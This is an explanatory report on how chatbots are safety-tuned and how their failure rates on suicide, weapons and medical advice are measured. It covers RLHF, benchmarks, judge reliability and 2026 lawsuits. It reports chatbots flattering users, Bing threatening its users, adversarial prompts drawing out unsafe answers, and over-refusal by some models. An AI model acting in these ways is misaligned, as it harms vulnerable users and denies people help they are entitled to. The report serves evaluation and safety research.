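# Can safety tuning reliably prevent chatbots from giving harmful advice?

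## What is safety tuning, and which advice is it meant to prevent?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that its developer has fitted to a very large body of text. That text contains much of what people know about medicine, drugs, weapons and suicide, and the model can repeat the dangerous parts as fluently as the useful ones. Developers filter the text beforehand, but they can't remove everything dangerous without also losing useful information, because the same fact about a drug can protect one reader and endanger another. They therefore add safety tuning, which is further training, after the model has learned language, that makes harmful answers less likely.

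All the major chatbots go through safety tuning, but researchers and plaintiffs still report answers that encourage suicide, give medical advice that should have come from a clinician, or help someone plan violence. The open questions are how often this happens, under what conditions, and whether more safety tuning can prevent it.

### From predicting text to answering people

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model passages of text and adjusts its parameters to make the actual next word more probable, repeating this across trillions of words. The resulting model continues whatever text it receives. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing’s chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, an early 2023 article from a careers charity, gives the example of a model extending a headline into an article. Given a question, such a model may answer it or produce five more questions, as on an exam sheet.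 Pretraining distinguishes good advice from bad only by how often each appears in the text.

The next step is training on supervised examples. For the original ChatGPT, OpenAI used conversations between a person and an assistant in which humans had written both sides, according to 80,000 Hours. The model trains on these the same way it trained on everything else, and so learns to reply. Some examples can show the assistant declining a dangerous request. An answer that declines a request is called a refusal, whether or not it includes an explanation or a referral.

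Examples of good answers give the model little information about which of two plausible answers is worse. For that, developers collect comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same message and picks the better one, and after many thousands of such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer y to a message x a score r(x, y), and the usual way to fit the scores is to assume that

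P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of two points means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The chatbot model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its standard objective is

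maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is the model before this stage of training, and E is the average over training messages x and the answers y that π generates to them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over π's own answers. The developer maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β penalises moving away from π₀ more heavily.

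Suppose, for example, that the starting model gives a certain refusal one time in a hundred and the tuned model gives it half the time. The natural logarithm of that fifty-fold increase is about 3.9, so with β at 0.1 the objective subtracts a penalty of about 0.39 points whenever the refusal comes up. The increase still improves the objective if the reward model scores the refusal well above the alternatives. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and is most accurate on answers like the ones people compared. Without the penalty, training tends to produce odd text that scores highly but that nobody would want to read.

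The reward is also an average over the messages in the training set, so rare messages have little weight and missing ones have none. The objective therefore pushes towards a low failure rate but doesn't guarantee a rate of zero.

According to an 80,000 Hours article, human labellers for ChatGPT gave good marks for politeness and for refusing questions that might be harmful, and bad marks for racist language or dangerous information such as how to build weapons. The article was prompted by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was threatening its users in February 2023. Bing often declined harmful topics, and it also ended its threats with smiley emojis. 80,000 Hours' best guess was that Bing had received too little of this training, or that the training had been poor. By August 2025, OpenAI's models did so well on the company's standard set of requests for forbidden content that the set no longer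 gave a useful signal, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing the results, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

### Written rules and AI graders

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and two labellers may disagree about what counts as dangerous. When the company changes a rule, old labels may conflict with the new version. Developers therefore write the rules down and have language models do much of the scoring. A grading model receives the rule, the message and the answer, and returns a score, which can replace r in the objective above. The rest of the training procedure stays the same. People still write the rules and check samples of the grading.

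OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic after GPT-4o began flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company took conversations resembling real ones, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% rarer for free users and 75% rarer for paying users, a large reduction that still left between a quarter and a third of the behaviour in place.

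The rules are partly public. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the outer limits and trains its models to respect them. Developers who build on the models give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses a similar document that it calls a constitution.

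Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI acknowledges that its present models do not fully meet the new Spec and says it is exploring other training methods to close the gap, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new versions line by line, finds in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have answers nobody would dispute, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases. If he is right, this matters for safety tuning, because a grader that works from a vague rule will give vague scores, and requests for risky advice are often difficult cases.

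Chatbot products also include more than a single tuned model. GPT-5 launched with a fast model for most questions, a slower one that reasons at length before it answers, and a router that picks between them. Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit, so two people who typed the same question could get answers from different models. Products also add safeguards such as filters on messages and answers, crisis banners and age checks. Developers who use a model through the API, the interface for building other software on it, don't get any protection that the consumer app adds. A harmful answer in ChatGPT may mean that the tuning failed, that a filter failed, or both, and a good result for the app is weak evidence about the underlying model.

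### Weapons, suicide and medicine

The Model Spec covers what the model should do, while OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) covers what customers may do. The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 has rules on each of the three kinds of advice. The rules differ because each kind of advice leads to harm in a different way.

Help with weapons comes closest to being banned outright. OpenAI prohibits using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use", including both conventional weapons and CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) weapons. The harm falls on other people, and a provider cannot reliably check why someone is asking. The ban still has to leave room for chatbots to discuss topics such as arms control or the history of a war. The main concern is uplift, meaning help towards a harmful act beyond what a person could easily find without the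 model. Uplift is hard to establish. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it applied its stricter biological and chemical safeguards to the reasoning model as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Which advice is off limits also depends on the user's age. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it would narrow ChatGPT's answers about weapons and security systems for anyone it classifies as a teenager, even in conversations that look harmless. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that the changes also limit how far the chatbot will reconstruct past mass attacks, and that OpenAI expected to begin the rollout within weeks.

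Suicide is different because chatbots are allowed to discuss it. OpenAI forbids the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. A nurse, a novelist, a bereaved parent and a person in immediate danger may send nearly the same message, and a good answer to one could be a terrible answer to another. A bare refusal can also do harm if it ends the only conversation a desperate person was willing to have. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes the company's aim as avoiding any help with the act, calming the situation and guiding the person towards real-world support. ChatGPT shows local crisis services, encourages the person to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help.

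Responding safely to a user in crisis depends on judging the person's state from text, and nobody does that well. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with outside groups, held a workshop on the problem in March 2026 with developers, clinicians and people with lived experience. Its *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* reports that any assessment of risk is a poor predictor of what a person will do, and that privacy limits what a company can look at. Some users would rather keep talking to the chatbot than accept a referral. A chatbot that validates a person's feelings can also slide into agreeing with their delusions. A list of forbidden words therefore cannot serve as the scoring rule for a suicide conversation, because the rule has to reward the right response to a person whose condition the grader does not know either.

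Chatbots are meant to answer medical questions by default, unlike questions about weapons. OpenAI names health as one of ChatGPT's most common uses, and refusing all health questions would be over-refusal, which means declining requests that are harmless or deserve help. OpenAI's current policy is aimed more at businesses than at patients. It bars customers from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. It also bars them from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials, and from automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review.

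The wording was broader a year earlier. In October 2025 the ban covered the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", with medical advice as a named example, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. The law firm read that revision as essentially an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability for its models' output. The newer text is plainly not aimed at a person who asks ChatGPT about their own rash.

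Harm in medicine comes mostly from answers that are false, that are true in general but wrong for the patient, or that fail to send someone to a doctor when they need to go that day. Training a chatbot to avoid such answers is harder than training it not to give weapons instructions, because the grader has to know the right answer. When OpenAI had people check its automated fact-checker on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the people and the fact-checker agreed 75% of the time on whether a claim was correct. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the fact-checker tended to catch more errors than the people did. This is encouraging about the fact-checker, but it also makes human scores a less certain standard of truth.

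In all three areas, supplying the harmful content that someone requested is harmful compliance, even if the chatbot adds a warning or a helpline number.

### The lawsuits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits against OpenAI in eight state courts, though people often describe them as one suit. The states coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and long passages are identical, as *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

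The states mainly allege that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Their examples cover all three kinds of advice. They allege that ChatGPT promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that it gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege that it fed paranoia and delusions, that some of its safeguards are easy to get around, and that OpenAI repeatedly released models with too little testing. Iowa's petition draws on earlier suits by families. In one, parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) describes another of these suits, in which parents say that ChatGPT told their teenage son a combination of drugs was safe, and that he died after taking it.

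The states want court orders to change how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It said that "no system can be perfect" but that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards, and it wants state policies that apply to the whole industry (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers has safeguards against content on subjects including self-harm and violence (Levy, *Eight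 states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

OpenAI introduced the teen version in August 2026, and every incident in the complaints may predate it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states answer that it is far from clear the current version is any less dangerous. The week before, Common Sense Media, a watchdog group for children's media, had said that some of the teen protections do not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until they do.

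Florida had already sued in June. Texas followed the eight states, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a chatbot that allegedly often gives harmful advice (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). In November, California's attorney general accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and called it a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

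These are largely consumer protection cases, so the outcomes will depend heavily on what OpenAI promised. OpenAI could win even if every incident took place, and a state wouldn't necessarily have to show how often ChatGPT gives harmful advice. Finding that rate requires tests.

### What "reliably" could mean

Let p(x) be the probability that a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a message x. A chatbot's wording is partly random, so the same message can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Someone who asks for reliable safety could therefore have at least three standards in mind.

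- **Average standard:** the mean of p(x), over the messages that people really send, is low.
- **Worst-wording standard:** p(x) is low even for the wording, or the whole conversation, most likely to draw out a harmful answer.
- **Zero-failure standard:** p(x) is 0 for every x.

A chatbot can do well on the average standard but badly on the worst-wording standard. In an invented example, 99% of risky requests are in plain words, and the chatbot fails on one in 10,000 of them. The other 1% are in some unusual form, and it fails on one in five. The average failure rate is only about 0.2%, but anyone who finds the unusual form gets harmful content about one time in five. A low average can also still affect many people. If a million users each sent one risky request a week, a 0.2% failure rate would mean about 2,000 harmful answers a week.

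Real figures show some of the same pattern. OpenAI tested the reasoning and fast versions of GPT-5, both since replaced by newer models, with known adversarial prompts, which are messages written to get an answer the model was trained to withhold. On requests involving violence, the reasoning model gave an unsafe answer about once in 1,000 times and the fast model about once in 19. These rates are averages over a fixed list of known techniques, so the rate for the worst wording must have been at least as high.

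The right standard depends on the advice. For weapons, it is hard to accept anything less than the worst-wording standard, because people who want to do harm will search for a wording that works, and one success may be enough. For medicine, average performance is a sensible starting point, because patients aren't trying to trick the system and human doctors make mistakes too. Neither standard fits suicide well. Most people in distress aren't trying to trick the model either, but a long, despairing conversation can lead to the kind of wording that makes it fail, and one failure can result in a death.

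The eight states are asking the courts for stronger protections and safety claims that are true, but the public argument tends to blur this request with the more demanding zero-failure standard. Altman had told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted the remark when announcing the suit and responded, as Opsahl reports, "we refuse to accept that." Taken literally, her reply demands zero failures, which no medicine or car achieves either.

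## How are failures measured, and what can a test prove?

Testers estimate a chatbot's failure probability p(x) by sending it messages, labeling its answers and counting the bad ones, because nobody can determine p(x) from the model's parameters. The estimate depends heavily on which messages they send and what they count as bad. The steps are much the same in tests about suicide as in tests about terrorism, the subject of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark.

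### From a prompt to a failure rate

A test starts with prompts, the messages that testers send to the chatbot. In a single-turn test, they send one message and score the reply. A multi-turn test needs someone to keep the conversation going, but asking people to act out a suicidal crisis repeatedly is slow, expensive and ethically doubtful. Many testers therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays a person with a given history and aim.

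VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an open-source test of this kind from Spring Health, a mental health company. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 personas for the simulated user to play. Clinicians set 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The last ten are a control group, and a chatbot loses marks if it treats them as suicidal. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team told them to match the persona's way of writing and to leave once the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many then ended the conversation in apparent frustration.

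Other teams base their tests on clinicians' scripts or data on real use. The company mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Transluce, a research organisation, used anonymised data on real ChatGPT and Claude conversations to make its 157 simulated users more realistic.

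Testers then send each prompt many times, because the answers vary. If a chatbot fails on a message 5% of the time, a single try will miss the problem 95% of the time, while 100 tries will miss it less than 1% of the time. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked each of several models 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times. Most of the team works for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental health chatbot that the study compares with general-purpose models.

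Repeating each question in a test gives a better estimate for that question, but it doesn't add new ones. Stamatis and colleagues had six questions in the highest risk category, and GPT-5.1 answered them directly 13.7% of the time on average. Almost all of that came from one question, which it answered directly 81% of the time. Without it, the average would have been about 0.2%. Even with 600 answers, the result depended on whether the test happened to include that question.

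A human rater or an automated judge (a language model or classifier) then labels the answers. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of answers that could have failed. VERA-MH, for instance, leaves out conversations in which the judge found no suicide risk and reports each rating as a share of the rest. Its makers recommend two conversations with each of the 100 personas, with up to 30 turns each. If 20 of those 200 conversations failed, the rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 7% to 15%. A test of that size can distinguish a bad chatbot from a good one, but not a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

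VERA-MH runs through the API and scores only the model's text, so a crisis banner in the consumer app does not affect the result.

### Measures that disagree about the same answer

Testers mostly use one of four measures. The refusal rate is the share of answers that decline the request. The direct-response rate is the share that address the question, whether or not the answer is harmful. The harmful compliance rate is the share that supply harmful content. With a clinician rubric, raters check each answer or conversation against a list of things a good response should do or avoid.

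Suppose a person writes that they can't see a way forward, then asks how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. The table shows how three possible answers would do.

| Answer | Refusal? | Direct response? | Harmful compliance? | Clinician rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the figure and nothing else | No | Yes | No | Fails: no question about safety, no crisis line |
| "I can't help with that" | Yes | No | No | Fails for the same reasons |
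| Asks whether the person is safe, offers a crisis line, then gives the figure | No | Yes | No | Passes |

All three answers pass a test for harmful compliance, because the figure is public and doesn't help anyone hurt themselves, but only one answer is good. A test that rewarded refusal would give the second answer the highest score, though a clinician would probably find it as bad as the first.

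Test results also show that chatbots are better at noticing signs of risk than at acting on them. When clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations for the VERA-MH validation study, only 1.5% of their ratings recorded a chatbot failing to notice a sign of risk, but 53% recorded it failing to ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reports that chatbots in research shared with TIME were good at spotting distress but often didn't refer the user to any help.

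The direct-response rate is easy to misread. In the study by Stamatis and colleagues, GPT-5.2 answered 60% of the 30 suicide questions directly. This is less alarming than it sounds, because it answered every question in the lowest risk category directly and almost none in the highest (0.17%), roughly as a careful doctor might. Ash's rate was 11%, partly because it gave direct answers to only about 5% of the lowest-risk questions. Stamatis and colleagues accept that this could be sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance, and the rate doesn't show which. If it is avoidance, the low rate is partly over-refusal.

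The choice of prompts can matter even more. The same study ran GPT-5.2 on prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and an automated judge labelled 29% of its answers on suicide and self-harm potentially harmful. The model responded appropriately nearly every time on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly unsafe requests, and did about as well on a test that used adversarial prompts across several turns. Researchers call a test saturated when every model gets close to full marks. A saturated test can still reveal that a model has got much worse, but it can't rank the good models or show that they have no other weaknesses.

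Which model ranks first can also depend on the measure. In mpathic's suicide test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for detecting, interpreting and responding to risk, while GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm, according to GeekWire. Evaluators thought that GPT-5.2 wasn't always proactive enough. Both models have since been replaced. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran ten models through 48,540 simulated conversations on subjects from learning to health. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They differed much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful, and their ranking changed with the weight given to each measure.

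### How far to trust an automated judge

Clinicians can't read tens of thousands of conversations every time a company updates its chatbot, so a language model usually labels them. That model may fail to recognize the same kinds of harmful advice as the chatbot does.

VERA-MH is designed to keep the judge's task narrow. The judge rates the chatbot in five areas: whether it detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human help, talks supportively, and stays within the limits of what an AI should do. In an early version, the judge received the whole rubric at once, and nobody could tell why it had chosen its ratings. Now it works through up to 35 questions, most with a yes or no answer, starting with the most serious failures in each area. A "yes" means that the chatbot did something harmful or left out something important. The judge then rates that area either "high potential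 for harm" or "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and moves on to the next. An area gets "best practice" only if the answer to every question is "no".

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues compared this judge's ratings with those of clinicians. They simulated 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six licensed clinicians took part, and three of them independently rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from. The judge then rated the same conversations using the same instructions.

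Raw agreement can mislead, because two raters who chose labels at random would sometimes agree. The study therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With three clinicians rating five areas per conversation, the ratings formed 1,350 pairs, and the clinicians disagreed in 229. If they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, they would have disagreed in about 975. Alpha is therefore 1 − 229/975, or 0.77. Researchers commonly treat 0.70 as the minimum for reliable ratings.

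GPT-4o, as the judge, did slightly better than that. Its agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.87). Three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82 in the same role. When a model judged the same conversations five times, its ratings hardly changed.

These figures are good, but they are averages over all the ratings, and safety depends mostly on the worst ones. The clinicians' majority view was "high potential for harm" in 106 cases. The four judges caught between 82 and 90 of them, so they missed 15% to 23% of the answers that clinicians considered most dangerous. The judges also raised false alarms, which nearly offset the misses in this sample. Clinicians gave the worst rating 23.9% of the time and GPT-4o gave it 21.8%, even though many individual labels were wrong. The errors can't be relied on to cancel out once failures become rare,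 because a few false alarms can then outnumber the real failures.

The clinicians are an imperfect standard too. Their most common disagreement was between the two extremes, with one calling a response best practice and another calling it potentially very harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's experts also disagreed, agreeing on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that their ImpactBench judge matched the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement half the time, and that the judge was two thirds of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

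The VERA-MH result also calls for caution. Spring Health built the test and employs all six clinicians, who had trained together on the rubric, so outside clinicians might agree less. The study covers an earlier version of the test. Agreement also varied by chatbot. With GPT-4o as judge, it was 0.92 on GPT-4o's conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's, though these figures are rough because there were only 30 conversations for each chatbot. During practice, the clinicians had also found it harder to rate chatbots consistently when their answers were longer and more complicated. If newer models write more of those answers, agreement will need to be checked again for each generation.

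### MentalHealthBench

Most mental health tests concentrate on emergencies, which make up a minority of conversations about mental health. On 23 September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). It also covers matters such as everyday stress, a difficult relationship or worry about someone else. The company wants to measure accuracy, practical judgement and respect for a person's choices as well as safety in a crisis.

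DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reports that MentalHealthBench has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, and that experts from 22 countries were involved. If those numbers are right, each conversation has about 4.3 criteria on average. Criteria written for one conversation can be much more specific than a general rubric. For instance, a good answer to a worried parent has to meet different needs than a good answer to the parent's teenager.

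OpenAI already uses MentalHealthBench routinely on new models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report from 7 October, has a section on the test, as does *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and came out later that month. Both reports also have a separate section on simulated adversarial users. Separating them makes sense because a test of broad quality and a test of worst cases measure different things.

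A score built from weighted criteria doesn't show how often a chatbot gives harmful advice. If each answer earns a share of the available points, a chatbot could score 80% because every answer leaves out something minor, or because four answers in five are perfect and the fifth is terrible. Measuring how often it does harm requires looking at the individual criteria that record serious failures.

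Another concern is that a company may write the benchmark used to test its own models. Publishing the benchmark helps, because outsiders can rerun it with other judges and look for gaps. They have already done this with HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier test of health advice, which Anthropic and Meta also use. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compared 20 models on 610 mental health conversations that clinicians picked from HealthBench, using three judges from different companies. The leading models were statistically tied, so a small lead on a benchmark like this is a poor reason to prefer one chatbot over another. The study also reported refusal separately, as a behaviour that matters for safety in its own right.

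### What zero failures can prove

If a chatbot fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n. When it does pass them all, a tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a chatbot passes all 10,000 trials in a test, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000.

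At ChatGPT's scale, that still leaves room for many failures. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". More than a billion people now use it each week. If 0.15% of a billion users have one such conversation each, that is 1.5 million conversations a week. At 3 failures per 10,000, ChatGPT could fail in up to 450 of them. The true number might be zero, but a test of 10,000 trials can't show that. To lower the upper bound to one failure a week, testers would need about 4.5 million trials with no failures.

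The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the real conversations, and that the judge catches every failure. None of these assumptions is quite true. Running VERA-MH 10,000 times would reuse the same 100 personas, so it would give much weaker evidence than conversations with 10,000 different people. If the judge caught only 80% of harmful answers, the upper bound would rise from 450 to about 560 a week. The 0.15% figure is also uncertain. OpenAI made that estimate more than a year ago, and warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change materially.

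Small failure rates also add up for one person who keeps trying. If each try has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

This assumes that every try has the same 1% chance and that the tries are independent. Either assumption can be wrong, and the real chance of success may then be higher or lower than calculated. For example, the 1% might be an average over a hundred wordings, of which one always works and the other 99 never do. Someone who keeps resending one of the 99 will never succeed, while someone who tries all the wordings certainly will. A person who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 100 tries.

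### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Running 4.5 million trials with clinicians checking the results is impractical. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) tried to predict rare failures from a much smaller test. It looked at p(x), which it calls the elicitation probability, for each message rather than scoring the message as a pass or a fail.

A message with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer will almost certainly pass an ordinary test. But a model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so a researcher with access to those probabilities can multiply them to calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer, even if it never appears. For behaviour that can take many forms, the researcher has to sample answers repeatedly instead. Both methods give a probability of failure for each message, and some messages are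 much more likely to fail than others.

The forecast uses the largest of these numbers. Extreme value theory describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the sample's size. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into the score −log(−log p) and found that the highest score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of messages. Extending this line gives a forecast for numbers of messages that nobody has tested.

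Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst of 100 messages has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The tenfold increase in messages has halved the exponent, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the worst of 10,000 messages will have a probability of 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%, and the worst of 100,000 about 18%. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 messages once would probably have seen no harmful answers, even though the worst message in a larger set would be much more likely to produce one.

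The researchers checked their forecasts against larger sets of messages, for behaviours that included helping to make dangerous chemicals. The forecasts held up for up to 1,000 times more messages than the method had used. This improves on the rule of three, which gives only an upper bound that is the same for every clean test of a given size.

The method still depends on later messages coming from the same source as the first ones. It can forecast what happens when many more people ask the same sorts of questions, but not what happens when somebody invents a new sort. A line that is straight over a thousandfold range also may not stay straight over a millionfold one. The method therefore suits the average standard better than the worst-wording standard.

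### Test prompts and real conversations

Some tests are deliberately harder than real use. OpenAI chose more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm because they were likely to draw out bad answers, and the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them. OpenAI says these error rates don't represent average traffic, so it would be wrong to apply the other 9% to 1.5 million weekly conversations and conclude that 135,000 fail. An answer can also fall short of the company's rules without being dangerous.

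Other tests may be too easy, because simulated users don't talk like people in distress. In the VERA-MH validation, clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at 2.9 out of 5 on average. Bentley and colleagues also report that the clinicians' impression of how openly each simulated user talked about suicide matched that user's instructions only 37% of the time. When the clinicians disagreed with the intended level of suicide risk, they nearly always thought it was lower, so some of the supposedly severe cases didn't come across as severe. Developers of newer tests are working on this. *K-Bench* (2026), which uses conversations of up to 20 turns, compares its synthetic patients directly with real conversations between people and AI. Its developers believe no earlier mental health benchmark had done this.

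The most direct check is to read real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues did this for Ash, in addition to using the four published test sets. They randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data, half from September 2025 and half from December. Ash's model is supposed to offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and can show a banner. An automated judge assessed every conversation four times. When it flagged a possible sign of suicide risk or self-harm that the classifier had missed, two psychologists read the conversation.

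They confirmed 80 such conversations. In 77 of them, the model had offered crisis resources anyway. In the other three, all about self-harm without suicidal intent, the user got neither the resources nor a banner. Some of these conversations would have been hard for a test writer to invent. For example, one user wrote about self-harm in a private code of symbols and colours, which the classifier missed but the model interpreted correctly.

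The study is useful evidence that real users' language is stranger than test prompts, but weaker evidence on whether the published tests predict real failures. The team audited only Ash, so nobody knows how GPT-5.2's 29% on one test set relates to its performance with real users. The audit also checked whether users received crisis resources, while the test sets mostly checked whether the answer contained something harmful. The people who built the product ran the study, and the users had opted in, so they may differ from those who hadn't.

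The failure rate also depends heavily on the denominator. The three failures are 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations, 0.38% of the 800 that the judge had flagged (the figure the team puts forward), and 3.75% of the 80 in which psychologists had confirmed a risk that the classifier missed. All three rates are correct. The last, which is 250 times the first, is the chance that the model also fails once the classifier has failed.

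To catch failures the judge had missed, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated labels. They found no failures, and the team used the rule of three to put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 involved suicide or self-harm. For a user at risk, those six are the relevant sample, and finding no failures in them is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 such conversations without a failure. At the sample's rate of one in a hundred, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 conversations to find that many.

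## Do chatbots still give suicide and self-harm content?

They do, but the newest models do it much less often than 2024 models did. In tests from 2026, current chatbots almost never encouraged suicide. Most of the remaining harmful content is either help with a task, such as writing a farewell note or a story, or a plain answer to a factual question from someone who may be in danger. Many replies with no harmful content still leave out something a clinician would have included.

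### Single questions in 2025

McBain and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can tell harmless questions about suicide from dangerous ones. Their 30 hypothetical questions ranged from statistics and policy to the process of an attempt and requests for therapeutic guidance. Thirteen clinicians, including psychiatrists and clinical psychologists, rated the risk of each question on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*. The team then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, for 9,000 answers in total. A chatbot that agreed with the clinicians would answer the low-risk questions directly and decline the high-risk ones, but the three chatbots were inconsistent.

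Newer models handle the two ends of such a scale well. In the similar test by Stamatis and colleagues, GPT-5.2 answered the lowest-risk questions directly but not the highest-risk ones. It responded directly to 18 of the 30 questions (60%). If the lowest risk category had six questions, like the highest, GPT-5.2 must have answered about 12 of the 18 intermediate-risk questions, where the right response depends most on who is asking.

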